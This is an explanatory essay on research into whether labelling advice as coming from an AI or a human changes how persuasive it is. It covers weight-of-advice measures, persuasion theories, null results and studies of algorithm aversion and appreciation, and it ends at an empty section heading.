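# When the source of advice stops mattering to how persuasive it is

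## How a source effect is defined and measured

People now take advice from AI systems on subjects such as health, law and politics, and psychologists have studied whether they treat it differently from human advice. The results conflict. In some experiments, people follow advice less when they think a machine produced it (algorithm aversion). In others, they follow it more (algorithm appreciation). In many, the supposed author makes no detectable difference. Interpreting these results requires separating the influence of the advice itself from the influence of its stated source.

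*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured a source effect by asking 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was close to the true weight of 164. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. All participants then guessed again. Because the number was identical, any difference in how much the two groups changed their guesses had to come from what they inferred about its origin, and that difference is the source effect. A content effect is the difference in influence between different messages attributed to the same source, as when an algorithm suggests 163 pounds to one group and 250 to another.

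Earlier studies often lacked this control. A patient who prefers a doctor's recommendation to a computer's may simply expect the doctor's to be better. Other studies had people choose between an algorithm's forecast and their own. Logg and colleagues object that people discount almost everyone's advice in favour of their own opinion, so rejecting the algorithm may reflect overconfidence and have little to do with machines. Measuring a source effect therefore requires comparing one adviser with another, and a result found against the average of a crowd may not hold against a single stranger or a recognised expert.

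### The judge-advisor system

Most experiments with numerical advice use a format that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The judge is the person who makes the final decision; the adviser is the person or system that advises. The judge answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then answers again, often with a small payment for accuracy. Researchers express the change as the weight of advice:

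weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, the adviser says 160, and the judge then revises the estimate to 124. The judge has moved 24 of the 60 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 24/60, or 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

Suppose two groups of judges see this advice under different labels. If the average weight is 0.4 both among those who think an AI gave it and among those who think a person did, the advice influenced both groups, but there was no source effect. If the AI group had revised its estimate only to 115, its weight would have been 0.25, and the source effect would have been 0.15 in the human adviser's favour. In the photograph experiment, the source effect was also 0.15 but favoured the algorithm, with a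 weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

A fuller design varies both source and content. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people how many heads they could see in pictures of crowds, and gave them advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In their third experiment, half of the advice was correct and half was double the true number. People gave the bad advice about 0.11 less weight than the good when they thought it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 less when they thought it came from the algorithm. The drop for bad advice is a content effect. It was larger under the algorithm label, so source and content interacted, which an experiment with only good advice would have missed.

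The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it gives a weight outside the range from 0 to 1 when a judge overshoots the advice or moves away from it. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, followed common practice by dropping the undefined cases and resetting weights outside the range to the nearer of 0 and 1. Each adjustment affected fewer than 5% of the answers in any of their three studies. In research on AI, however, the reset could hide aversion to machines, because someone who dislikes machines enough to move away from a machine's advice gets a zero, the same score as someone who ignored it.

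Average weights on advice can also hide differences in how people use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, repeat a warning from earlier research that a mean weight of 0.3 can arise in more than one way. A judge might move 30% of the way toward the advice every time, or ignore it on 70% of trials and adopt it fully on the rest. Similarly, the averages under an AI label and a human label could be equal even if one label led some readers to embrace the advice and others to reject it, so it helps to compare the whole distributions. In their own task, 89 people judged the mix of blue and orange in a display over many trials, with a machine's advice each time, and simple averaging was the most common strategy.

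### The same design with arguments

An argument for a policy gives people no numerical estimate to move towards, so researchers measure the change in attitude directly. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Their 2025 preprint describes the procedure most fully. Participants, who thought they were answering a public opinion survey, first reported what they knew about one of four little-debated policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and rated their support for it from 0 to 100. They then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and corrected for factual errors by the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the message attributed to an "expert AI model", attributed to a "policy expert", or with no author named.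 Participants then rated their support again, answered an attention check and said who they thought had written the message, and the researchers told them the truth.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, which shows that the messages worked, but only a comparison between the randomised groups can show whether the label mattered. Other things that might raise a second rating, such as a wish to please the researchers, should not bias that comparison because randomisation should spread them evenly across the groups. The design has no natural maximum like a weight of 1, so nobody can say whether a ten-point shift reflects more or less influence than a weight of 0.4.

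### Persuasion, trust and reliance

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or favours. Reliance is acting on advice or adopting its answer, regardless of how one feels about the adviser. Trust is the expectation that the adviser is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. People often rely on things they do not especially trust, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload as reasons. Love and colleagues, like many in the field, treat the weight of advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This can cause confusion, because people can say they trust an adviser less while following its advice more.

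In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) found algorithm aversion when they measured trust but not when they measured opinion change. They gave 196 people two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, each with an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". The arguments moved opinion by roughly 5 to 9 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the two advisers. However, the AI adviser received lower approval scores: 49 against 59 in the insanity case, and 54 against 62 in the parole case, where the gap fell just short of statistical significance. A second study, with 211 people, added a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 5. The AI scored slightly lower than the human on competence and reliability (3.14 against 3.47) and much lower on moral qualities such as integrity (2.54 against 3.48). How much people trusted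 an adviser had almost no correlation with how far their opinions shifted.

Counting how often a person's answer matches the AI's can overstate reliance, because it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The weight of advice and the "switch fraction", which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, avoid this by recording a first answer. Both are designed for one question, one piece of advice and one decision, but a conversation with a chatbot seldom has that structure. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who agrees with a model's argument but rejects the recommendation it supports, and ask whether that user relied on the model. The older measures require a clear separation between the user's contribution and the machine's, which a long exchange may not contain.

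### What a null result can mean

When the label makes no significant difference, there are four possible explanations. One is that people judged the advice on its merits, but the null result alone is no reason to prefer it to the other three.

People may have noticed the author but found the content more informative than the author's identity. Gallegos and colleagues suggest something similar for their own result, since the messages relied on evidence and factual writing tends to persuade no matter who signs it. The elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory of persuasion, predicts the same for readers who think hard about a message. If this explanation is right, weaker arguments should persuade far less. Gallegos and colleagues used one message per policy and did not vary its strength, so their experiment cannot settle the question.

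Readers can also rely heavily on the source and still show no source effect if they find the two sources equally credible. Both labels in the policy experiment included the word "expert", and Gallegos and colleagues concede that this may have shaped the result. Adding a source that readers consider unreliable would help show whether they rely on the source. Wang and Du told people that estimates of the coins in a glass came from a trained or an untrained adviser, and people gave the estimates weights of 0.51 and 0.20, respectively. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the trained adviser's estimates were also more accurate.

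Another possibility is that people learned nothing new from the label. In the unlabelled group, 31% guessed that an AI had written the message, 39% guessed that a human had, and the rest were unsure. For the 31%, an AI label would only have confirmed their guess, which shrinks the contrast between the AI label and no label. This explanation applies much less to the contrast between the AI and human labels, since 89.3% of the people who saw the human label believed it.

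Finally, the study may have been too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, complains that psychologists routinely write "no effect" when they have only a non-significant result, which a small sample can produce even if the effect is real. He recommends the equivalence test, in which the researcher names the smallest difference that would matter and then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. Narrower bounds require larger samples. If the true difference is zero, a study needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 per group for a tenth of a standard deviation.

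Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a gap of 3 points. The AI label was 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. This rules out a 3-point gap but not one of 2.5 points, which would be about a quarter of the messages' effect. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the interval extended to 3.74 points less, so a 3-point gap can't be ruled out for them. The comparison with no label sets a tighter limit on the size of any gap, with a difference of 0.11 points and an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Aydin and Malle instead computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. In their first study, the parole data were about four times as likely if the two advisers were equally persuasive as if they differed. For the insanity plea the ratio was only about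 two, which they call inconclusive.

The bound below which an effect counts as negligible depends on the use. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain research, where the bound can be 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because that is the smallest change at which patients say they feel slightly better. Political persuasion has no such natural threshold, and Gallegos and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter across a whole electorate.

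### When neither content nor source explains the change

People can also move towards advice for reasons that have little to do with its merits or its author, such as uncertainty about their own estimates. Wang and Du showed one group blurred photographs of coins and another group clear ones. The group with blurred photographs gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the other group. They were less confident in their own estimates, but the two groups trusted the adviser practically equally.

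The distance between the advice and a person's first view also affects how much weight they give it, though researchers disagree about how. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that people gave less weight to both very near and very distant advice. Near advice often left the estimate unchanged but made people more confident in it, so a weight of zero does not prove that they disregarded the advice. Love and colleagues cite other experiments in which distant advice carried more weight or distance made no difference.

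The style of a message can also persuade readers. Language models write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, and they tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and reinforcing their existing views. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users confuse this polish with reliability. An experiment that compared a polished message with a plain one would record a content effect, because the messages differ, but a reader won over by polish or flattery has not weighed the advice by its content in any useful sense. To isolate the influence of style, an experimenter has to hold the facts and arguments constant and vary the style, or hold the style constant and vary whether the claims are true. Changing the author's name does neither, so two groups can respond identically to an AI label and a human one while both accept the same confidently stated error.

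## What persuasion theory predicts about sources

Psychologists struggled to explain how a source's expertise affects persuasion. Experts were more persuasive than non-experts in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to account for all three results with a single theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*.

The theory's central concept is elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. This ranges from ignoring the arguments to comparing each one with what they already know and reaching their own verdict. Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated if they enjoy thinking or if the topic affects them personally. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, distraction and how clearly the author writes. A patient may care deeply about a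 diagnosis but be unable to follow the medical reasoning, and so may have only the doctor's credentials to judge it by.

Petty and Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people respond to a message's arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to heuristic cues, such as the author's expertise, that let them judge the message without examining its arguments. Petty and Cacioppo propose a trade-off between the two, so a source matters most as a cue when elaboration, or thinking about the arguments, is low. Attitudes formed through the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-arguments better, but they aren't necessarily correct. Petty and Cacioppo compare a careful reader to a student who can work through an exam question from knowledge of the subject and still get it wrong.

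### The 1981 experiment

The best-known test is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played recordings to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, supposedly so the students could rate the broadcast quality. Each recording argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

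The researchers varied three things independently. Half of the students read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them, and the other half read that the changes would come in ten years. Half thought the recording drew on a report by a local high school class, and half thought it drew on one by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The students also heard either strong or weak arguments. The strong ones used statistics, such as evidence that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about the author's friend, who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

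Both versions contained eight arguments. Chaiken (1980) had found a similar result by comparing two arguments with six, but Petty and colleagues objected that a large number of arguments can impress people who don't think about any of them.

The students' attitudes to the exam, on a standardised scale where higher numbers mean more support, were as follows:

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
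|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students, the average source effect was about 0.1 and the content effect was about 1.1. When the exam would not affect them, the source effect rose to about 0.7 and the content effect fell to about 0.3. A group who heard no recording scored −0.18. Only the two groups who heard strong arguments about an exam next year supported it significantly more than this group did.

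This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each of the eight groups had about 18 students, and the finding that expertise mattered more at low relevance only just reached statistical significance. The tiny source effect at high relevance comes from roughly 36 students per source, about half the number that Lakens's calculation requires to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation. But Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, also found this pattern with magazine advertisements for a fictitious product, endorsed by either a celebrity or an ordinary person. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a teaching page, cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter of 134 effects, which supported the prediction that argument strength matters more when people think more.

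In the 1981 study, students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. The supposed expert scored 6.8 and the non-expert 5.7, but the author scored 7.6 when the arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. The students' opinion of the author depended more on the arguments than on the stated credentials. If readers judge AI-written text the same way, a good argument could make up for an AI label that would otherwise have lowered their opinion of the text.

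### Other ways a source can matter

In the model, a source can be a reason in itself as well as a cue. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) gives the example of a beauty product advertised by an attractive person, whose looks may be evidence that the product works. Similarly, if an essay claims that AI can write competent legal arguments, the fact that an AI wrote the essay is evidence that a careful reader should take into account.

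A source can also change how much people think about a message, particularly when they are unsure whether it deserves their attention. Kruglanski and Thompson describe an experiment by Puckett and colleagues (1983) in which people read a proposal more carefully if its author was socially attractive. This made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. An AI label could have the same effect if curiosity or suspicion made people read more closely. Its average effect on agreement across strong and weak arguments might then be close to zero, even though it had changed how carefully people read.

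Later versions of the theory add that a source can affect how much confidence people have in their own thoughts. Petty and Briñol's *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (2008) describes this as one of a few processes through which any feature of a message or its author can persuade. It can reverse an expert's usual advantage. Suppose someone reads a weak argument, thinks of several objections, and only then learns that the author is an authority. The reader may conclude that the information was accurate and the objections therefore sound, and be less persuaded than if the author had no authority. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) reported this reversal in *When Credibility Attacks*.

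The source's remaining role is to bias readers, who may examine every argument and still judge them more generously because of who wrote them. The best evidence for this comes from research on a rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model.

### How a source can bias careful readers

In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) propose that people want to reach a certain level of confidence in a judgement with as little effort as possible. They start with simple rules such as "experts know best". If these leave them less confident than they want to be, and they have the time and knowledge, they also examine the arguments, which is called systematic processing. People can use a rule and examine the arguments at the same time. The arguments may then override the rule, the effects of the two may add up, or the rule may shape how people interpret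 the arguments.

Chaiken and Maheswaran's *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) examines this last possibility. Participants read a favourable description of a fictional telephone answering machine, supposedly from either Consumer Reports, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants thought that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would carry weight and that the machine would be sold in their area. Others thought that they were among many respondents whose individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. All participants then rated the machine and wrote down their thoughts about the description.

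Participants who thought their opinions were unimportant followed the source and gave little weight to the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered responded to the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. In those cases, the arguments alone determined their attitudes if the source and arguments conflicted, but the source had some additional influence if the two agreed.

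When the description was ambiguous, the source also affected what the careful participants thought about the product itself, even though they had evaluated the arguments. Those who believed they were reading Consumer Reports thought more favourably of its features than those who believed they were reading a Kmart pamphlet, and these thoughts affected their ratings. An experiment that uses only clear, well-argued messages would miss this effect. Much real advice on politics, health or personal matters is closer to the ambiguous description.

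### What people believe about machines and persuaders

A source cue can only work if people have a belief about that kind of source. "Written by an expert" helps a message because people think experts are usually right. Beliefs about machines are newer and less settled. Sundar and Kim (2019) proposed that many people hold a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people made airline reservations with a human or machine agent. People who believed strongly in the rule were more willing than others to give the machine their credit card details, but the two groups did not differ with the human agent. The experiment measured willingness to disclose information, so it shows that such a belief can affect behaviour but not that it makes arguments more persuasive.

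The same label can also bring an unfavourable belief to mind. In Aydin and Malle's second study, participants rated the AI legal adviser only slightly below the human on competence but far below on moral qualities. An AI label could therefore make advice more persuasive on an arithmetic problem and less persuasive on a parole decision, and a study that averaged over both tasks might find no effect.

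According to Friestad and Wright's (1994) persuasion knowledge model, people learn over their lives what tactics advertisers, salespeople and others use, and why. When they recognise a tactic, they see it differently. A shop assistant's compliment, for example, now looks like a sales technique. They may then discount the message, but not always, because they may consider the tactic fair.

This theory suggests that two kinds of notice differ in how they affect readers. Identity disclosure means telling readers only that the author is an AI, which gives them no particular motive to suspect. Researchers have since used live conversations to test intent disclosure, where people are told what the AI is supposed to make them believe or do. Petty and Cacioppo also list a warning of persuasive intent among the things that can change how hard people think about a message and whether their thinking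 favors it.

### When an AI label should matter

An AI label can have an effect only if readers notice it, believe it, and expect an AI to be better or worse than the alternative author on the subject. If they do, the effect should be largest among people who have little stake in the question, are distracted, or cannot follow the arguments. For example, a layperson reading a technical recommendation about pensions may be highly motivated but still have to rely on the label. The effect should be smaller among people who care about the question and understand it, provided that the arguments are clearly good or clearly bad. When the arguments are ambiguous, the label should affect these readers too, particularly if they see it before the text, because it can then influence how they read.

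These predictions cast some doubt on the idea that, in the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the label made no difference because people were concentrating on the arguments. Whether colleges may pay student-athletes presumably had little effect on most participants' lives. That is low relevance by the standards of the 1981 experiment, so the source should have mattered more.

A simpler explanation is that readers found the two labelled authors equally credible, which requires no assumption about how hard people were thinking. Still, people who agree to read a message for a survey may read it more closely than they would online.

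People may also ignore a source's reliability without scrutinizing the content much. Zemborain and Johar (2007), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion*, studied how people form impressions of a political candidate. Participants with highly ambivalent attitudes responded similarly to more and less reliable sources. Zemborain and Johar propose that less ambivalent people check a source's reliability before accepting its message, while highly ambivalent people are open to influence from anyone.

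### Whether the effect of a label lasts

Most labelling experiments measure attitudes within minutes, but people may remember an argument after they have forgotten where it came from. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and Macmillan's social psychology textbook credits Hovland and Weiss (1951) with the first evidence for it. If it applies to AI labels, a label that makes people sceptical today may have little effect on them next month.

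Researchers dispute what counts as evidence of a sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) distinguish two patterns. In the relative sleeper effect, a credible source persuades more at first, but its advantage fades while the influence of the less credible source stays roughly level, so the gap closes without anyone becoming more persuaded. In a true sleeper effect, the message from the discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. Researchers often failed to find the true effect, and some doubted that it existed.

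Across 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues reliably produced the sleeper effect only when participants noted the important arguments as they read, learned after reading that the message was unreliable, and then rated the author's trustworthiness straight away. A label at the top of an article does not meet these conditions, though one at the bottom might come closer. Even a relative sleeper effect would matter for disclosure, because the difference in persuasiveness between labelled and unlabelled messages could disappear within weeks.

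### Is the theory too flexible?

Because the elaboration likelihood model allows a source to play so many roles, it can explain almost any result after the fact. If an AI label reduces persuasion, it was a negative cue. If it has no effect, people were thinking about the arguments. If it increases persuasion, it made them pay closer attention to strong arguments. Critics reasonably ask what result would count against the model. Measuring motivation is also a problem. Johnson and Eagly argue that researchers from different traditions have used the word "involvement" for different things.

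Defenders reply that the roles make different predictions if an experiment varies argument strength as well as the source. A source that acts as a simple cue should help weak and strong arguments alike. A source that makes people think more should widen the gap in persuasiveness between them, as Puckett and colleagues found. Researchers can also set the level of elaboration in advance, which limits which roles are likely. I think this answers the objection for experiments designed this way.

 
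An experiment that varies only the label, however, cannot tell the roles apart, and the model will fit whatever it finds.

Kruglanski and Thompson raise a more basic objection with their "unimodel", which treats sources and arguments as two kinds of evidence that people use in the same way. One person reasons that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and that freon, a refrigerant, damages it. Another reasons that experts are right, and that an expert wants freon banned. Both conclude that freon should be banned by applying a general rule to a particular fact. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the classic experiments made sources look special by describing them in a few words, usually before a much longer set of arguments. Inattentive people may have used the source only because it was easier to take in.

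In one experiment, students read a one-page CV of a supposed education specialist, then his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. The CV showed expertise either in university curricula or in physical education for children. On a scale from −4 to 4, students the exam might affect rated it 0.22 on average when the specialist's expertise was relevant and −0.95 when it was not. Among students the exam would not affect, expertise made no significant difference. This reverses the 1981 finding that a source's expertise mattered more to students the exam would not affect. In another experiment, having to remember a nine-digit number weakened the influence of expertise when the CV was long, but not when a two-sentence summary replaced it.

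Petty, Wheeler and Bizer (1999) replied that the elaboration likelihood model never equated sources with cues. In that model, a source can also serve as an argument, so a motivated student who studies a long CV and draws conclusions from it is following the central route. This is a fair reading of the 1986 model, but it means that "careful readers ignore the source" was never a safe summary. The two theories lead to similar practical predictions for AI. A short label such as "written by AI" is easy to use without much thought, while a detailed account of a system's error rate would mainly influence people willing to read it.

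### When discounting a source is rational

Careful readers can also have good reason to consider the source. Suppose an argument for a policy rests on a statistic that readers cannot check. They think the policy has a 50% chance of working, and would raise this to 80% if they were sure the statistic was right. If a good source makes them 95% sure, their estimate becomes 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50%, or 78.5%. If a poor source leaves them only 45% sure, it becomes 63.5%.

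The source effect is the difference in trust (0.5) multiplied by the difference the statistic would make (30 points), or 15 percentage points. If the statistic were nearly irrelevant and could raise the chance only from 50% to 52%, the source effect would be one point. For this reader, the source matters more when the argument is stronger, but it stops mattering if the reader can verify everything, as with a short calculation. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise a belief according to how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true or false.

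Readers can also have good reason to discount accurate statistics. An author who wants to persuade may report only the favourable ones, so readers can infer little from the absence of unfavourable evidence. Knowing the author's aim is therefore useful even if every sentence is true.

People sometimes reason this way. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues (1998) in which students learned that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a new exam, according to a poll of either 10 or 1,000 students. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while poll size made no difference to the others.

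The students in the 1981 experiment seem to have been less cautious. When the exam would affect them, statistics from a high school class persuaded them almost as much as statistics from the Carnegie Commission, though they couldn't check either. They may have thought hard about what the figures implied without asking whether the figures were true. Someone who reads a fluent AI-written argument this way could think hard about it and still accept an invented statistic.

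## Experiments with numerical advice

An estimate such as "163 pounds" comes with no reasons or style to examine, so people can judge it only by how plausible it looks compared with their own estimate and by what they know about the adviser. The stated source should therefore be most likely to matter with this kind of advice.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from studies that used the judge-advisor system, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. Sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation in the results, so Bailey and colleagues looked for other explanations. Age, gender and how individualistic a country's culture is made no detectable difference, but how the researchers had described the adviser did. People moved 32% of the way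 towards the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

Only the description still predicted the weight of advice once the analysis took the other factors into account. Uncertain questions and payment for accuracy predicted it when tested alone, but not in the joint analysis. The actual accuracy of the advice also predicted it when tested alone, but Bailey and colleagues left accuracy out of the joint analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results. Their finding therefore doesn't show that people are insensitive to how accurate advice is.

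The effect of the description may also be smaller than it looks. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, although the evidence was weak within each of the three groups. Adjusting for the missing studies gives weights of 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41, which cuts the advantage of a good description over a neutral one from 0.11 to 0.05.

### Egocentric discounting

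People usually move less than halfway towards the advice of someone who is as accurate as they are. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. The halfway benchmark comes from statistics. Suppose that the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance, σ². If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is:

[(1 − w)² + w²] × σ²

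This variance is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals 0.50σ². At the average weight of 0.39 it is 0.52σ², so discounting an equally accurate adviser loses very little accuracy. Discounting a better adviser loses much more. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the variance to 0.20σ². A weight of 0.39 leaves it at 0.41σ², about twice as high. Even the 0.48 that people give to well-described advisers leaves it at 0.33σ².

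One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. This fits evidence that they take more advice when they know little or the question is hard. When the adviser's description was neutral, Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Another explanation is that people worry more about bad advice than they hope for good advice, which could explain why they treated advisers with a neutral description much like poor ones.

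Some of the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion is open to the objection that people may simply have been discounting advice in general.

### Aversion after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of what happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

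Before the main task, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Another group saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The model predicted more accurately than the participants but still not well, with an average practice error of 23 percentiles compared with their 27. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes had less effect. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with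 it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The pattern also appeared when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They made nearly twice as much error as the model, yet seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one study this difference was not significant. Pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

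These results are narrower than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. They do not measure a source effect, because the model and the humans made different predictions. The all-or-nothing choice can also exaggerate a slight preference. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, but a weight-of-advice measure might have shown little difference. Finally, Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent, and complain that later researchers cited the study as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

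### Appreciation when the advice is identical

Logg and colleagues found the opposite of aversion when they gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. The photograph experiment was one of several:

| Task | Human source | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 275 participants combined | 0.37 | 0.21 |
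| How much one person would like another as a date | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, with a student sample | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | One person from a pool of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The dating result is the most surprising, since few people think of romance as something to calculate. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgement and decision making, to predict this result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

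The algorithm's advantage was about the same whether the human adviser was a crowd or one stranger. People may not have given much extra weight to advice from a crowd, but these results come from separate experiments with different participants.

In the last experiment in the table, participants showed algorithm appreciation but underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's. The 671 participants learned that the human estimate came from one person and that the algorithm's drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be accurate, they should have given the person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of nearly 1. They fell short by 0.26 for the person and by 0.66 for the algorithm.

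Two conditions weakened the preference. One was when the model's estimate competed with people's own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but without any feedback. They found that 88% of participants preferred to be paid according to the model's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. This supports the view that some apparent aversion to algorithms is really overconfidence in one's own judgement.

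Logg and colleagues also tested the effect of expertise by comparing 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. All made forecasts, such as whether the UK would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

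People's understanding of the word "algorithm" may also have helped. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define it, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and 26% described a step-by-step procedure. People with these ideas might well trust an algorithm with numbers. They may or may not extend the same trust to a chatbot, which produces fluent text and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

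### Attempts to reproduce aversion

Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, so their results don't rule out that people become averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Testing this properly requires a single experiment that gives people identical advice under different labels, along with feedback. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues did this in two preregistered studies, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. They originally wanted to find out whether mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion, so they first tried to produce aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but not perfect.

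The researchers found no aversion to algorithms that needed reducing. People gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as an algorithm's than when it was labeled as a person's. Advice labeled as combining the two did no better than advice labeled as the algorithm's alone. This is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an algorithm make mistakes reliably turns people against it, but the conference abstract gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

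The way researchers measure reliance may explain the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, compared two groups of studies. Feedback moved people from favouring the algorithm to favouring human judgement when they chose between forecasts, but it moved them the other way when they received a forecast as advice and could revise their own. The tasks also differed, because the choice studies gave people facts about each case and the advice studies gave them a series of past values. Harvey and De Baets suggested that the measure caused the reversal. People who choose must reject one forecaster completely, whereas people who revise can use a flawed forecast as far as they think it deserves.

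People also showed no aversion to algorithms in a task that involved no revision. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions. The information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers varied. They did not systematically favour the human answers, even though some of the questions were subjective.

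In other studies, the source made no difference in either direction. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, had people forecast world events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found the advice. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. People can therefore respond to the content of even a bare number by comparing it with what they already believe.

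### Personal AI, enterprise AI and human experts

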